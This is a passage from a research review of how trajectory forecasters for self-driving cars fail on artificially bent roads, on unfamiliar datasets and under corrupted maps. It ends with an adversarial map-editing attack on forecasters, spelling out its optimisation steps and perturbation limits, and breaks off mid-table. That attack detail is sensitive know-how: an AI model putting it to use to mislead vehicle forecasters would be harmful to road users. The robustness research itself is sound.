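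Rahimi and Alahi tested two other attention-based forecasters, Wayformer and AutoBots. Their Offroad score is a summed distance past the road edge, not a percentage, and is averaged over six modes and all the bends. On Argoverse 2, it rose from 0.68 to 4.16 for Wayformer and from 0.30 to 1.19 for AutoBots. On nuScenes, it rose from 2.73 to 8.89 for Wayformer and from 1.93 to 4.69 for AutoBots. Wayformer's 4.16 corresponds to about 25 m of overshoot per scene, summed over all the points of all six paths. The score can't be converted into an HOR, because a single path that goes far off the road could produce the same total as six that each leave it slightly.

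In that study, the comparison between models is more useful than the absolute scores. Wayformer was more accurate than AutoBots on ordinary scenes in both datasets, with a minADE of 0.87 m against 0.92 m on Argoverse 2 and 1.08 m against 1.27 m on nuScenes. On bent roads, however, its Offroad score was about twice that of AutoBots on nuScenes and more than three times as high on Argoverse 2. A developer who chose between the two by displacement error would therefore have picked Wayformer, even though it strays farther on bent roads.

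Traffic generators must also draw paths that fit a map. Lee and colleagues tested a version of Path Diffuser without its lane-based candidate paths, along with a plain diffusion baseline. Bending the maps hardly changed the share of paths that strayed more than 4 m from a centreline, which went from 5.7% to 5.5% for the modified Path Diffuser and from 5.1% to 5.0% for the baseline.

That is weak evidence that the generators followed the bends. The recorded traffic scored 5.5% on this measure, so the 4 m rule evidently flags a good deal of normal driving. Most of the baseline's vehicles also barely moved, which keeps their paths near the lane whatever the road's shape. The sideways distance from the lane centre at the end of the path gives a clearer result. It grew from 1.25 m to 1.90 m for the reduced Path Diffuser and from 1.63 m to 2.48 m for the baseline, while the recorded paths, bent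 with the road, stayed at about 1.1 to 1.2 m.

The table collects the overall results. Only rows with the same measure and the same treatment of the bends are comparable.

| Source | Dataset and forecast length | Model | Measure | Original roads | Altered roads | Treatment of bends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahari and colleagues | Argoverse, 3 s | LaneGCN | HOR, most probable mode | 1% | 66% | searched, worst per scene |
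| Bahari and colleagues | Argoverse, 3 s | WIMP | HOR, mode nearest truth | 1% | 63% | searched, worst per scene |
| Bahari and colleagues | Argoverse, 3 s | DATF | HOR, mode nearest truth | 2% | 82% | searched, worst per scene |
| Hallgarten and colleagues | Argoverse, 3 s | LaneGCN | ORP | 0.7% | 38–64% | fixed shapes, worse of left and right |
| Hallgarten and colleagues | Argoverse, 3 s | MultiPath++ | ORP | 1.7% | 66–73% | fixed shapes, worse of left and right |
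| Abouelazm and colleagues | Argoverse 2, 6 s, 100 scenes | HPTR | HOR, apparently over all paths | 1.5% | 66% | apparently worst of 54 |
| Rahimi and Alahi | Argoverse 2, 6 s | Wayformer | summed overshoot | 0.68 | 4.16 | averaged |
| Rahimi and Alahi | Argoverse 2, 6 s | AutoBots | summed overshoot | 0.30 | 1.19 | averaged |
| Rahimi and Alahi | nuScenes, 6 s | Wayformer | summed overshoot | 2.73 | 8.89 | averaged |
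| Rahimi and Alahi | nuScenes, 6 s | AutoBots | summed overshoot | 1.93 | 4.69 | averaged |
| Lee and colleagues | Argoverse 2, 6 s | Path Diffuser without lane candidates | paths over 4 m from centreline | 5.7% | 5.5% | overall rate on bent maps |
| Lee and colleagues | Argoverse 2, 6 s | Diffusion baseline | paths over 4 m from centreline | 5.1% | 5.0% | overall rate on bent maps |

The forecasters in the table date from about 2020 to 2023, and newer evaluations don't always report off-road rates. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) tests Wayformer, SceneTransformer, MTR and AutoBots by training them on part of the Waymo data and holding back certain scenes, including some with unusual road layouts. It reports displacement errors, miss rates and collisions, but no off-road rate. One example of a held-back layout is a fast, straight road with few crossings, where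 a forecaster that always predicts driving straight ahead would do well.

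## Are the altered roads fair, and do forecasters fail on real unfamiliar roads?

A forecast that leaves a bent road counts as a failure only if a driver could have taken the bend, and it matters in practice only if similar roads exist. Bahari and colleagues showed fairly convincingly that a car can follow the bends, but not that drivers would approach them as the altered scenes assume. They also found real places where LaneGCN predicts leaving the road, but did not measure how common such places are. Tests on real roads withheld from training show larger errors, but those roads differ from the training roads in much more than their bends.

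### Could a driver take the bends?

To check that the bends are drivable, Bahari and colleagues ran a rule-based lane follower on the altered scenes in place of a forecaster. It steers towards the centre of the lane using model predictive control, which repeatedly chooses the steering and acceleration that give the best path over the next few moments. It uses a bicycle model, which treats each pair of wheels as one wheel, to predict how the vehicle will respond. The lane follower's HOR rounded to 0% on the original roads and on all three kinds of bend.

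They then compared the results with and without the speed limit the attack normally imposes, using only vehicles whose recorded speed was too high for the new road.

| Measure | With speed limit | Without speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lane follower, HOR | 1% | 3% |
| LaneGCN, HOR | 85% | 92% |
| LaneGCN, SOR | 33% | 47% |

Undrivable roads therefore can't explain most of LaneGCN's failures, and the speed limit makes the attack weaker, not stronger.

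The lane follower left the road in only 3% of scenes, though, which looks too low. Without the speed limit, every vehicle in this group was going too fast for its tyres to grip on the tightest part of the road. The lane follower may have braked, cut the corner, or not reached the tightest part in time. A simple bicycle model can also corner harder than real tyres allow, unless the controller caps its sideways acceleration. So the lane follower's result shows that a well-steered car has a path to follow, but it is weak evidence that real tyres would hold the car on that path. The speed limit is a better safeguard against scenes that demand more grip than real tyres have.

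The limit allows a sideways acceleration of 6.9 m/s², and most drivers stay well below that. If a driver takes the example smooth turn at 6 m/s instead of the permitted 9.3 m/s, the sideways acceleration falls to 2.8 m/s², and a forecast that goes straight on ends 3.8 m from the road's centre instead of 9.8 m. If the edge of the road is 3 m to the right, 3 of the 30 points are off the road instead of 13. The forecast still fails, but only narrowly, and it would pass on the mirror-image bend with an edge 6 m away.

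A more serious objection is that the vehicle's history doesn't show it braking for the bend. If a vehicle recorded at 14 m/s has to slow to 9.3 m/s, a driver braking at 3 m/s² would need about 1.6 seconds, so most of the two-second history would show braking. The attack instead scales the whole history down evenly. At 9.3 m/s, the vehicle is also only about half a second from the start of the bend, and some drivers would already be turning the wheel.

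Navarro and colleagues raise a similar concern about attacks that simulate hostile drivers, where implausible motion, rather than a weakness in the forecaster, may cause the larger error. This concern applies less to the scene attack, because the map shows the bend and the correct forecast still follows it. But the history lacks realistic braking before the bend, so a forecaster that has learned to associate braking with bends might fail less often on a real approach to the same road. Adding that braking to the history and rerunning the attack would show how much this matters.

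*TerrainForge* models the vehicles' motion in more detail, but it changes the road's height and friction rather than bending the lanes. The method first infers the wheel torques that reproduce each vehicle's recorded speed on the original road. It then applies the same torques in simulations of the original and edited roads, and shifts the recorded vehicle by the difference between the two simulations. With no edit, the result therefore matches the recording exactly. On four hill profiles not used to fit the vehicle model, the simulated speeds differed from those of CarSim, a commercial vehicle simulator, by at most 0.007 m/s (root mean square).

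*TerrainForge* also shows why the surrounding traffic has to respond to an edited road. In 18 episodes, it compared simulations in which every vehicle responded with ones in which the vehicle in front kept its original motion. The median across episodes of the largest difference in the gap to that vehicle was 1.52 m for crests and 1.41 m for dips.

None of this settles whether the scene attack's bends are fair. The multi-vehicle simulations keep every vehicle on its recorded course as seen from above, with fixed torques, so no driver reacts to the new road. If the steering were also fixed, a car would drive straight off a new bend, so the method would need a model of the driver before it could check a bend. *TerrainForge* also doesn't test trajectory forecasters. It trains a model to predict how an edit changes the final gap between the car and a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist ahead, but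 only to choose which edits are worth simulating in full.

### Do such roads exist?

Bahari and colleagues looked for real counterparts of their altered roads in OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers maintain. They took 20,000 random squares, 200 m across, from each of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico. LaneGCN's map encoder, MapNet, turned each square into a list of 128 numbers, and a clustering method sorted these lists into 1,000 groups to make them searchable. For each altered road, the researchers retrieved the ten real squares with the most similar numbers and ran the forecaster on them.

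The forecaster predicted off-road driving in all four places, including South Street in New York, so its failures happen on real roads too and are not just a product of the bending formulas. The paper also shows retrieved roads where the forecast stayed on the road.

The study gives examples of failures on real roads but no failure rate. The share of retrieved roads that caused a failure would be hard to interpret, because the search looks for real roads that resemble altered ones the forecaster already gets wrong. The 20,000 squares from New York were a random sample of the city's roads, so running LaneGCN on all of them would have given a much closer estimate of its failure rate on real roads than the 66% from the scene attack.

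Using MapNet as the encoder weakens the claim that the altered roads exist, because MapNet is part of LaneGCN, the forecaster under test. Two roads therefore count as similar if LaneGCN represents them similarly. Since LaneGCN learned its features from Pittsburgh and Miami, it might give nearly the same numbers to two unfamiliar roads that a person would easily tell apart. Bahari and colleagues describe the resemblance as partial. Comparing the roads by curvature would have been a more independent test. This problem affects only the resemblance, because a failure on a real street counts no matter how the researchers found the street.

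The test is also limited because OpenStreetMap supplies roads but not the tracked vehicle histories that a forecaster needs. Those histories must have come from somewhere else, so the traffic was borrowed or invented. The objection about braking and steering before the bend applies here too.

### Do errors in the labels inflate the failures?

A good forecast can count as off-road if the map of the drivable area is wrong. Bahari and colleagues traced over 90% of the off-road cases on unmodified scenes to such mistakes, so LaneGCN's true HOR on those scenes may be closer to 0.1% than to the reported 1%.

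Mislabelling in the map can explain very little of the 66%. The attack bends the drivable area along with the lanes, so labelling mistakes carry over to the altered scenes, and trying 60 bends gives the search 60 chances to push a forecast onto a badly labelled patch. But the lane follower almost never counted as off-road on maps with the same mistakes, and LaneGCN's failed forecasts had on average about 10 of their 30 points off the road, which is a lot for a small gap in the map to cause. Mistakes in the other direction, such as a verge marked as drivable, would hide failures. Label noise is a serious problem when ranking forecasters whose off-road rates are all around 1%, but a minor one at the rates seen on altered roads.

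Pseudo-labels are a bigger source of doubt, though mainly for displacement errors. Hallgarten and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial futures make these errors uncertain, and a difference in speed alone can make them large. Suppose the car in the pseudo-label takes the example bend at 9.3 m/s, and the forecast follows the same line at 8 m/s. After three seconds the forecast is 3.9 m behind, so it counts as a miss, and its average error is about 2 m. LaneGCN's best mode had an average error of 2.1 m on single turns. From that number alone, we can't tell whether the forecast missed the bend or only got the speed wrong. Off-road predictions don't have this ambiguity, because driving too slowly along the right lane can't take a car off the road.

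The off-road rates of DATF and WIMP also depend partly on pseudo-labels, because which of their modes counts depends on the "true" path, and that path is artificial on an altered road. LaneGCN's rate doesn't have this problem because it uses the most probable mode.

### Other datasets and other cities

Testing on real traffic from an unfamiliar place avoids both invented histories and pseudo-labels, but many things change at once. Feng, Bahari and colleagues (*UniTraj*, 2024) converted nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and the Waymo data to a common format, with two seconds of history and six seconds to predict. They trained three forecasters, MTR, Wayformer and AutoBot, on each dataset and tested them on all three datasets.

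Their main measure is Brier-minFDE, which adds a penalty of (1 − p)² to minFDE, where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to its best mode. The penalty is never more than 1, so large differences must come from the distance. These are the results for MTR, where lower is better:

| Training data | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
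| Argoverse 2 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

MTR's error on Waymo scenes was more than twice as high after training on Argoverse 2 as after training on Waymo. Dataset size could explain part of this gap, since the Waymo training set had 1.8 million trajectories, compared with 180,000 for Argoverse 2 and 32,000 for nuScenes. But a gap remained when Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot on 30,000 samples from each dataset. Its error on Waymo scenes was 3.22 after training on Waymo, 5.07 after Argoverse 2 and 6.88 after nuScenes.

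Datasets also differ in how their makers track vehicles and draw maps. To reduce that problem, Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot on one city at a time within a single dataset, nuPlan, using 10,000 samples per city. The version trained on Boston had an error of 2.2 in Boston and 4.1 in Pittsburgh, where the version trained on Pittsburgh had 2.4. The gap between the two versions was much smaller in Boston, where the Pittsburgh version had an error of 2.7. The version trained on Singapore did worst in Pittsburgh, at 4.9, but traffic in Singapore drives on the left, so that result is weak evidence about the effect of road shape.

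The breakdown by type of path is more relevant to bends. Between 54% and 68% of the trajectories in each dataset are straight. When MTR trained only on nuScenes, its error on that dataset was 2.58 on straight paths but about 4.8 on left and right turns. Adding the other two datasets to the training cut the error to 2.31 on straight paths, 2.82 on left turns and 3.53 on right turns. Forecasters trained on too little variety seem to be weakest where the path curves, which fits the results on altered roads. The failures aren't the same, though, because a driver turning at a junction has chosen among several lanes, while a driver on a bent road only has to follow one. *UniTraj* reports displacement errors and not off-road rates, so its results can't show whether the forecasts left the road.

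Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, extended this kind of test to 24 datasets. They trained a reduced version of the forecaster QCNet on each dataset and tested it on the other 23, which gave 552 pairs. They also trained a separate network to summarise scenes from all the datasets, and used its summaries to measure how much any two datasets differ. Errors tended to be higher when the training and test datasets differed more, with a rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean the two orderings matched perfectly).

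The measure of difference between datasets combines road layout with driving behaviour, traffic and the type of road user, and five of the datasets contain only pedestrians. The ratio of average speeds between two datasets alone gave a rank correlation of 0.62. So a forecaster can do badly on a new dataset largely because the traffic there moves at a different speed, even if the roads are not difficult.

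A new dataset can also contain familiar roads. Both nuPlan and nuScenes include scenes from Boston and Singapore, so Zong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, trained only on nuPlan's Pittsburgh scenes before testing on nuScenes. They suggest that forecasters fail in a new city because lane width, road alignment and traffic differ, but a change of city alters all of these together.

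### Road layouts withheld from one dataset

Navarro and colleagues took a more controlled approach, withholding some road layouts from training within a single dataset. For the Environments part of their benchmark, they turned the map of each of about 45,000 Waymo scenarios into a graph. They described each graph with NetLSD, a method based on how heat would spread through the graph's connections, and grouped the descriptions into ten clusters. The most distinct clusters became the test set, which held about 15% of the scenarios. Of the rest, 70% of the total went to training and 15% to validation on familiar layouts.

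The table gives minFDE, in metres, on familiar and withheld layouts. The last row gives results for a small network that receives only the vehicle's own motion, without the map or surrounding traffic.

| Forecaster | Familiar layouts | Withheld layouts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBot | 2.53 | 3.46 | +37% |
| SceneTransformer | 3.88 | 4.56 | +17% |
| Wayformer | 2.72 | 2.93 | +8% |
| MTR | 3.24 | 3.49 | +8% |
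| Motion only | 8.04 | 7.68 | −5% |

When Navarro and colleagues split the same scenarios at random, minFDE changed by no more than 1.3% for any of the five, so the increases come from the choice of layouts, not from chance.

The motion-only network's final error fell slightly on the withheld roads, so they were not simply harder to predict, although its miss rate rose from 68% to 72%. Every forecaster with a map got worse, which suggests that some of what they had learned about maps or traffic didn't carry over. The comparison can't separate the two, because the motion-only network has neither. The forecasters with maps still kept most of their advantage, since even SceneTransformer's final error was 4.56 m, compared with 7.68 m for the motion-only network.

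These results provide little evidence about sharp bends, because vehicles drive nearly straight on most of the withheld layouts. Navarro and colleagues conclude that the difficulty there is predicting braking and acceleration. A forecast that misjudges speed on such a road can end several metres from the true position while staying in its lane.

The way they chose the layouts may even prevent the benchmark from testing the scene attack's bends, which leave the connections between lanes intact. If the graphs record only connections, a bent road and its original have the same graph and fall into the same cluster. In that case, Environments tests unfamiliar connections without sharper curves, the reverse of the scene attack.

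A closer match would withhold real roads according to how much they curve. Navarro and colleagues mention an earlier benchmark, Frenet+, that does something similar by grouping scenes by features such as lane deflection and holding some groups back. Measuring the off-road rate on such a split would show whether forecasters' predictions also leave the road on real bends, where the recorded histories show drivers already slowing down.

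## Why do forecasters keep going straight when the road turns?

Forecasters probably rely too much on the vehicle's recent motion, but that can't be the only reason they fail on altered roads. When Hallgarten and colleagues removed that motion from LaneGCN's input, the model predicted off-road driving more often. The results fit better with the explanation that forecasters do use the map, but in ways that work only on the kinds of road common in their training data.

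There are five main explanations, and several could be true at once.

| Explanation | What goes wrong | What we should see if it is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| History as a shortcut | Recent motion predicts the future so well that the network learns to neglect the map | Hiding the history makes forecasts follow the bend |
| Too few sharp bends | The network has rarely met such roads | Giving turns more weight in training keeps forecasts on the road |
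| Left–right imbalance | One direction of turn is rarer in the data | Failures concentrate in the rarer direction |
| Coordinates | In x–y coordinates, each new bend is a new pattern of numbers | The same network copes once its coordinates follow the lane |
| Training only the best mode | The other modes never learn to stay on the road | The best mode stays on the road and the others leave it |

### The history as a shortcut

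Bahari and colleagues examined the training data to explain why LaneGCN's predictions almost never left the original roads but often left the altered ones. They found that in most scenes a vehicle's past motion contains enough information to predict its future, so a forecaster has little need for the map. A vehicle usually carries on straight if it is on a straight road, or keeps turning if it is halfway round a corner. The scene attack removes this clue because the bend it adds starts ahead of the vehicle.

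Bahari and colleagues call this speculation and leave the testing to others. They add that it is compatible with earlier experiments in which the map made LaneGCN more accurate, because those experiments used ordinary scenes. Hallgarten and colleagues suspected the same thing after plotting forecasts on bent roads and seeing that the predicted paths hardly changed with the bend.

Researchers who train networks to drive by imitating an expert call a similar difficulty the copycat problem. A network that receives past observations may learn to repeat its previous action instead of responding to the scene. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) describes this as a shortcut and addresses it in a driving simulator. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) detects it by measuring how well past actions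 predict the next one. The imitating network's next action was easier to predict than the expert's, which suggests that the network was partly repeating its own past actions.

The same measurement would work on a forecaster. If the history predicts the forecasts much better than it predicts real paths, the forecaster relies too heavily on the history. Some difference is inevitable, though, because forecasts are smoother than real driving.

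The comparison with imitation learning is imperfect. Many imitation studies got their best results by giving the network no past observations, whereas a forecaster needs them to determine how fast the vehicle is going and whether it is braking or turning. In tests on Argoverse 2, *HiMAP* (2026) got poor results when it predicted from only the vehicle's current state and the map.

### How much does the map improve benchmark scores?

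The shortcut is plausible only if a forecaster can score well while making little use of the map. The cleanest test is to train the same network with and without a map. Schmidt, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Navigation Maps for Learning-Based Motion Prediction*, did this on Argoverse for LaneGCN and HiVT, an attention-based forecaster. They also tried a navigation map from OpenStreetMap, which shows where the roads run but not the individual lanes. In one version, a second network that had the HD map guided the training, but the forecaster itself received only the navigation map.

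The table gives minFDE over six modes, in metres.

| Forecaster | No map | Navigation map | Navigation map, guided training | HD map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 1.28 | 1.21 | 1.17 | 1.08 |
| HiVT | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 1.03 |

The HD map reduced the final error by about 0.2 m, or 16–17%. A navigation map alone provided about a third of that improvement for LaneGCN and more than half for HiVT.

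An average gain of 0.2 m can come from a few scenes where the map greatly reduces the error. A map that made no difference in 19 scenes out of 20 but cut the error by 4 m in the twentieth would produce that average. Schmidt and colleagues' results suggest something like this. LaneGCN had fewer very large errors with a navigation map than without one, and in one of their examples the version without a map missed a turn that both versions with a map predicted.

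Newer forecasters that use no map have come closer to the accuracy of those that do. *A Fast and Map-Free Model for Trajectory Prediction in Traffics* (Xiang, Zhang and Nan, 2023) reports a minFDE of 1.18 m on the Argoverse validation scenes. *Intra-Agent Motion and Inter-Agent Relation Learning for Map-Free Trajectory Prediction* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to 1.13 m, only 5 cm worse than LaneGCN with its HD map. The 2025 network separates each vehicle's motion into a smooth trend and short-term deviations. It then estimates where every vehicle is heading and, from that, how the vehicles will affect one another.

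That result makes the map look less useful than it is, because it comes from comparing a new design with one from 2020. The best forecaster with a map in Xiong and colleagues' comparison, DSP, had an error of 0.99 m. They list HiVT only without its map, at 1.25 m. The map also seems to matter more on Argoverse's separate test set, where Xiang and colleagues report errors of 1.69 m for HiVT without a map and 1.31 m with one. That gap is almost twice as large as the one on the validation scenes.

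Forecast length probably matters too, since the last two seconds of motion are less useful for predicting the sixth second ahead than the first. *Frozen LLMs as Map-Aware Spatio-Temporal Reasoners for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2026) found that the benefit of adding a map became apparent as the forecast got longer. A network may therefore learn less from the map when trained on a benchmark with a three-second forecast, like Argoverse, than on one with a six- or eight-second forecast.

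Giving a forecaster more of the map doesn't always help. In *Recall to Predict* (2026), doubling the number of map lines from 128 to 256 cut minADE from 0.713 to 0.669 m, but doubling it again to 512 raised the error to 0.710 m. The paper suggests that distant, irrelevant roads diluted the network's attention.

"Map-free" can also mean different things. According to *SIPTraj* (2026), most recent map-free forecasters replace the HD map with an overhead view built from cameras and lidar. *BEVTraj* (2025), for example, aims to get the road's structure from sensors instead of a stored map. Good scores from such systems don't show how well a forecaster can predict without information about the road. Xiang and Xiong's forecasters are better evidence because they receive only vehicle tracks, although even those tracks partly reveal where the lanes run.

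These results show that training on Argoverse rewards map use only fairly weakly. They don't show that a forecaster with a map neglects it.

### What happens without the history?

Hallgarten and colleagues tested the shortcut more directly by retraining LaneGCN and MultiPath++ in two ways. In one, they hid the target vehicle's history in half the training examples but supplied it during testing. In the other, they removed it from both training and testing. The ORP figures for altered roads use the same fixed bends as before.

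| Forecaster | History | minADE, original roads | ORP, original roads | ORP, single turn | ORP, double turn | ORP, ripple road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | always present | 0.65 m | 0.7% | 38.2% | 63.9% | 61.2% |
| LaneGCN | hidden in half of training | 0.66 m | 0.7% | 45.7% | 59.6% | 57.2% |
| LaneGCN | removed | 0.98 m | 1.0% | 54.7% | 68.6% | 67.8% |
| MultiPath++ | always present | 0.77 m | 1.7% | 65.5% | 67.1% | 72.9% |
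| MultiPath++ | hidden in half of training | 0.78 m | 1.6% | unclear | 69.7% | 74.5% |
| MultiPath++ | removed | 1.14 m | 1.8% | unclear | 73.8% | 78.1% |

The two unclear entries look like a mistake in the published table. For these variants on single turns, it lists ORPs of 97.8% and 98.7% and miss rates of 56.8% and 75.5%, but those miss rates are identical to the variants' miss rates on the original roads. The 97.8% and 98.7% are probably the single-turn miss rates, printed one column too early, in which case the real ORPs are missing.

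Hiding the history in half of training had mixed effects on LaneGCN. Its ORP fell by about four percentage points on double turns and ripple roads but rose by more than seven on single turns. This is a weak test of the shortcut because the history was available during testing. A network could learn to use the map when the history is missing and still rely on the history when it is present.

Training forecasters without any history is a much stronger test, and ORP rose in every case with a usable figure. If reliance on the history were the whole problem, these forecasters should have learned to use the map and followed the bends more often.

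This result doesn't rule out a broader version of the shortcut. The scene is centred on the vehicle and rotated to match its heading, so straight ahead is always the same direction in the network's input, even without a history. Since most vehicles in the data drive straight, the network could still do well by predicting a path in that direction.

But LaneGCN without a history evidently did more than that. On the original roads its ORP was only 1.0%, compared with 14.5% for the fixed-acceleration baseline, which uses no map, so LaneGCN must have been getting the shape of the road from either the map or the surrounding traffic. On the altered roads, where both the map and the traffic followed the new bend, its ORP of 55–69% was no better overall than the baseline's 58–62%. The comparison on the original roads is a little unfair to the baseline, because one of its modes accelerates hard and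 is likely to overshoot corners. Even so, LaneGCN seems to have learned to use road information in a way that worked on familiar roads but failed on sharp new bends.

Not knowing the vehicle's speed probably accounts for much of the increase in minADE, but it can't explain the off-road predictions.

### Are there too few turns in the data?

Turns are less common than straight driving. In *Improving Movement Prediction of Traffic Actors using Off-road Loss and Bias Mitigation*, Niedoba, Cui and colleagues (2019) examined three datasets, including Argoverse. More than two-thirds of the paths in each dataset were straight, meaning that the vehicle's heading changed by no more than 20 degrees.

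RasterNet, a forecaster that takes the map as an image, was trained on 240 hours of driving data. Its average error six seconds ahead was 4.54 m on straight paths and 7.50 m on turns. Most of the difference was in direction, not speed. The sideways error was five times as large on turns (3.12 m compared with 0.61 m), while the error along the path rose only from 4.37 m to 5.64 m.

Giving turns twice as much weight in training reduced the forecast error on turns from 7.50 to 6.97 m but slightly increased the error on straight paths. This is direct evidence that the imbalance makes forecasts of turns less accurate. However, forecasts for turning vehicles strayed an average of 0.44 m from the lanes those vehicles could use, up from 0.39 m.

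Ordinary turns may be the wrong examples to add. When a vehicle has already started turning, its history shows the turn, so the network can predict the rest by continuing the curve. The scene attack presents a straight history followed by a sharp bend, and doubling the weight of every turn does little to single out such cases. A better test would reweight only the turns that begin after the history ends.

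Rebalancing seems more practical than Hallgarten and colleagues suggest. They argue that it would mean discarding most of the straight driving and labelling a great deal of data, but Niedoba and colleagues' heading rule finds the turns automatically, and reweighting discards nothing. A lack of suitable examples is probably part of the cause, since training directly on altered roads reduces the off-road rate, though many failures remain.

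LaneGCN's higher failure rate on sharper bends does not by itself support this explanation, because a forecaster that always went straight would also fail more often on sharper bends. On a smooth turn of power 1, a vehicle that continues straight for three seconds at 10 m/s ends up only 1.8 m from the centre of its lane and is usually still on the road.

The evidence for a left–right imbalance is weaker. Bahari and colleagues suggested that dataset biases caused LaneGCN's extra failures on left-hand bends, citing Niedoba and colleagues. But Niedoba and colleagues reported errors for left and right turns combined, so their results can't show whether either direction is harder. The attack's scoring could also produce the asymmetry. When Feng and colleagues trained MTR on three datasets together, it was less accurate on right turns than on left turns, the opposite of what the imbalance explanation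 would suggest for LaneGCN.

Adding a mirror image of every training scene would easily balance left and right turns, although the mirrored traffic would drive on the other side of the road. Even if this removed the asymmetry, it would not explain the failures that occur in both directions.

### Coordinates and the training of modes

Most forecasters describe positions in x–y coordinates centred on the vehicle. On a straight road, the centreline 20 m ahead has a sideways coordinate of zero. On the example smooth turn, the same part of the centreline is 5 m to the left, and each new bend has different coordinates. A network that has learned to follow familiar curves may therefore get new ones wrong. A Frenet frame measures position along the centreline and sideways from it, so a vehicle that keeps to the centreline has a sideways offset of zero on every road. Following an unfamiliar bend is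 then described in the same way as following a straight road.

This explanation has the strongest experimental support. Hallgarten and colleagues cut the off-road probability on altered roads by more than 90% by converting the inputs and outputs of LaneGCN and MultiPath++ into lane-based coordinates. They did not change the networks' design or add altered roads to the training data.

Their success doesn't rule out the shortcut, though. In a Frenet frame, continuing the recent motion keeps a vehicle in its lane, so a network could rely on the vehicle's past motion as much as before and still follow the bend. The conversion also picks out the lanes the vehicle might follow, which is a large part of using a map. The experiment shows that coordinates matter a great deal, but not whether the network itself makes more use of the map.

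The remaining explanation is "winner takes all" training. In Niedoba and colleagues' version, each training example adjusts the probabilities of all the predicted paths but changes the positions in only the one nearest the true path.

That can explain why some alternative paths are bad, but the failures on altered roads also affect the best ones. Bahari and colleagues calculated off-road rates using only the most probable path or the one nearest the pseudo-label, and training should have corrected those paths most.

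Rahimi and Alahi provide some indirect support for this explanation. They added a penalty for off-road points in every mode, which reduced the total overshoot on altered roads by 15% to 59%, depending on the forecaster and dataset. But the penalty also gave the network new information about where the road ends. Comparing these results with those from penalising only the mode nearest the true path would show how much of the improvement came from training the other modes.

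### Is this overfitting?

LaneGCN had an ORP of 0.7% on the original roads, in scenes that Hallgarten and colleagues had kept out of training. It therefore didn't overfit in the usual sense, which means doing well on training examples and badly on new examples of the same kind.

"Overfitting to common layouts" is justified in the narrower sense that the forecasters learned a relationship between motion, map and future path that holds for typical scenes in their datasets but fails on other drivable roads. LaneGCN's results without a history are the best evidence for this. Navarro and colleagues' results on withheld layouts also support it, although most of those roads were nearly straight. None of these experiments shows that the forecasters memorised particular streets.

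The phrase also implies that the layout alone is to blame, although the altered scenes combine a sharp bend with a history that shows no braking or steering before it. Starting the bend 10 m behind the vehicle, and bending the history to match, would help separate the effects of the two. At 9.3 m/s, roughly the last second of the history would then follow the curve. If forecasts now stayed on the road, the missing clue in the history would be the main problem, but if they still left it, the main problem would be the unfamiliar road shape.

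## What happens when the road is ordinary but the map is wrong?

A small change to a map can double a forecaster's error at the end of the predicted path. The forecaster fails because it relies on the map, which is not why it fails on an altered road. The best-known attack of this kind edits maps stored on a server, but its published results depend on an attacker knowing more than a real one could. More recent attacks interfere with maps that a car builds from its own cameras, but the main study of them measured the car's planned route, not its forecasts of other vehicles.

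### An attacker who edits the stored map

The attack by Zheng and colleagues edits the map on the server before the car downloads it. The attacker also needs access to all the forecaster's parameters in the white-box version, but only to its predictions in the black-box version.

The attack looks for the altered map x′ that solves

maximise ADE₁₀ + FDE₁₀, subject to C(x, x′) < ε

where x is the true map around one vehicle, C measures how much the map has changed, and ε is the limit on that change. ADE₁₀ and FDE₁₀ are the errors of the best of ten modes, so the attack gains nothing by spoiling nine modes if the tenth still follows the true path. It doesn't aim for any particular wrong prediction.

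The formula also requires the attacker to know the vehicle's recent motion, to compute the forecast, and the path it really took, to compute the errors. Someone who edits a map on a server before the car downloads it has neither. The attack also produces a separate false map for each vehicle at each moment, whereas a real car would use one downloaded map to forecast all the traffic around it.

The results are therefore best read as an estimate of what a perfectly informed attacker could do. A realistic attacker would need a single false map that misleads the forecaster about many vehicles, however they move, and Zheng and colleagues did not test such a map.

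### Three ways to change the map

The kind of change depends on the map's format:

- **Faint pixel changes.** In an image map scaled from 0 to 1, every pixel may change by up to 0.03.
- **Flipped pixels.** The attack switches at most 50 pixels between 0 and 1, in a local map of 100 × 100 pixels.
- **Moved lane points.** In a map made of coordinates, each point may move by up to 1 m along the x-axis and 1 m along the y-axis.

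The white-box attack uses projected gradient descent, which improves the false map in small steps:

x′ₘ₊₁ = Π(x′ₘ + α · sign(∇L))

L is the sum of the two errors. Its gradient ∇L shows, for each pixel or coordinate, which direction of change would increase L. The attack moves every value by α in that direction, and Π pulls back any value that passes the limit. Zheng and colleagues set α to a tenth of the limit and ran 100 rounds, so a lane point moves by up to 10 cm along each axis per round. To flip pixels, the attack instead picks the five with the largest gradients in each round.

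The black-box attack uses particle swarm optimisation, which starts with a set of candidate maps, called particles, and repeatedly moves each one towards the best candidates found so far. An image has too many pixels for this to work well, so the attack places two rectangular patches on the map and searches only over their position, size and rotation. With 50 particles and 30 rounds, that takes about 1,500 runs of the forecaster. For lane points, the attack uses 100 particles and 100 rounds, which takes about 10,000 runs.

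### Results on nuScenes

Zheng and colleagues attacked four forecasters that predict six seconds ahead, using 9,040 road users from the nuScenes validation set. Trajectron++ and AgentFormer use image maps, while PGP and LaPred use lane points. Each cell gives ADE and FDE in metres for the best of ten modes.

| Forecaster | True map | White-box, faint pixels or moved points | White-box, flipped pixels | Black-box |
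|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 2.37 / 5.36 | 4.43 / 11.11 | 3.45 / 8.51 | 2.71 / 6.67 |
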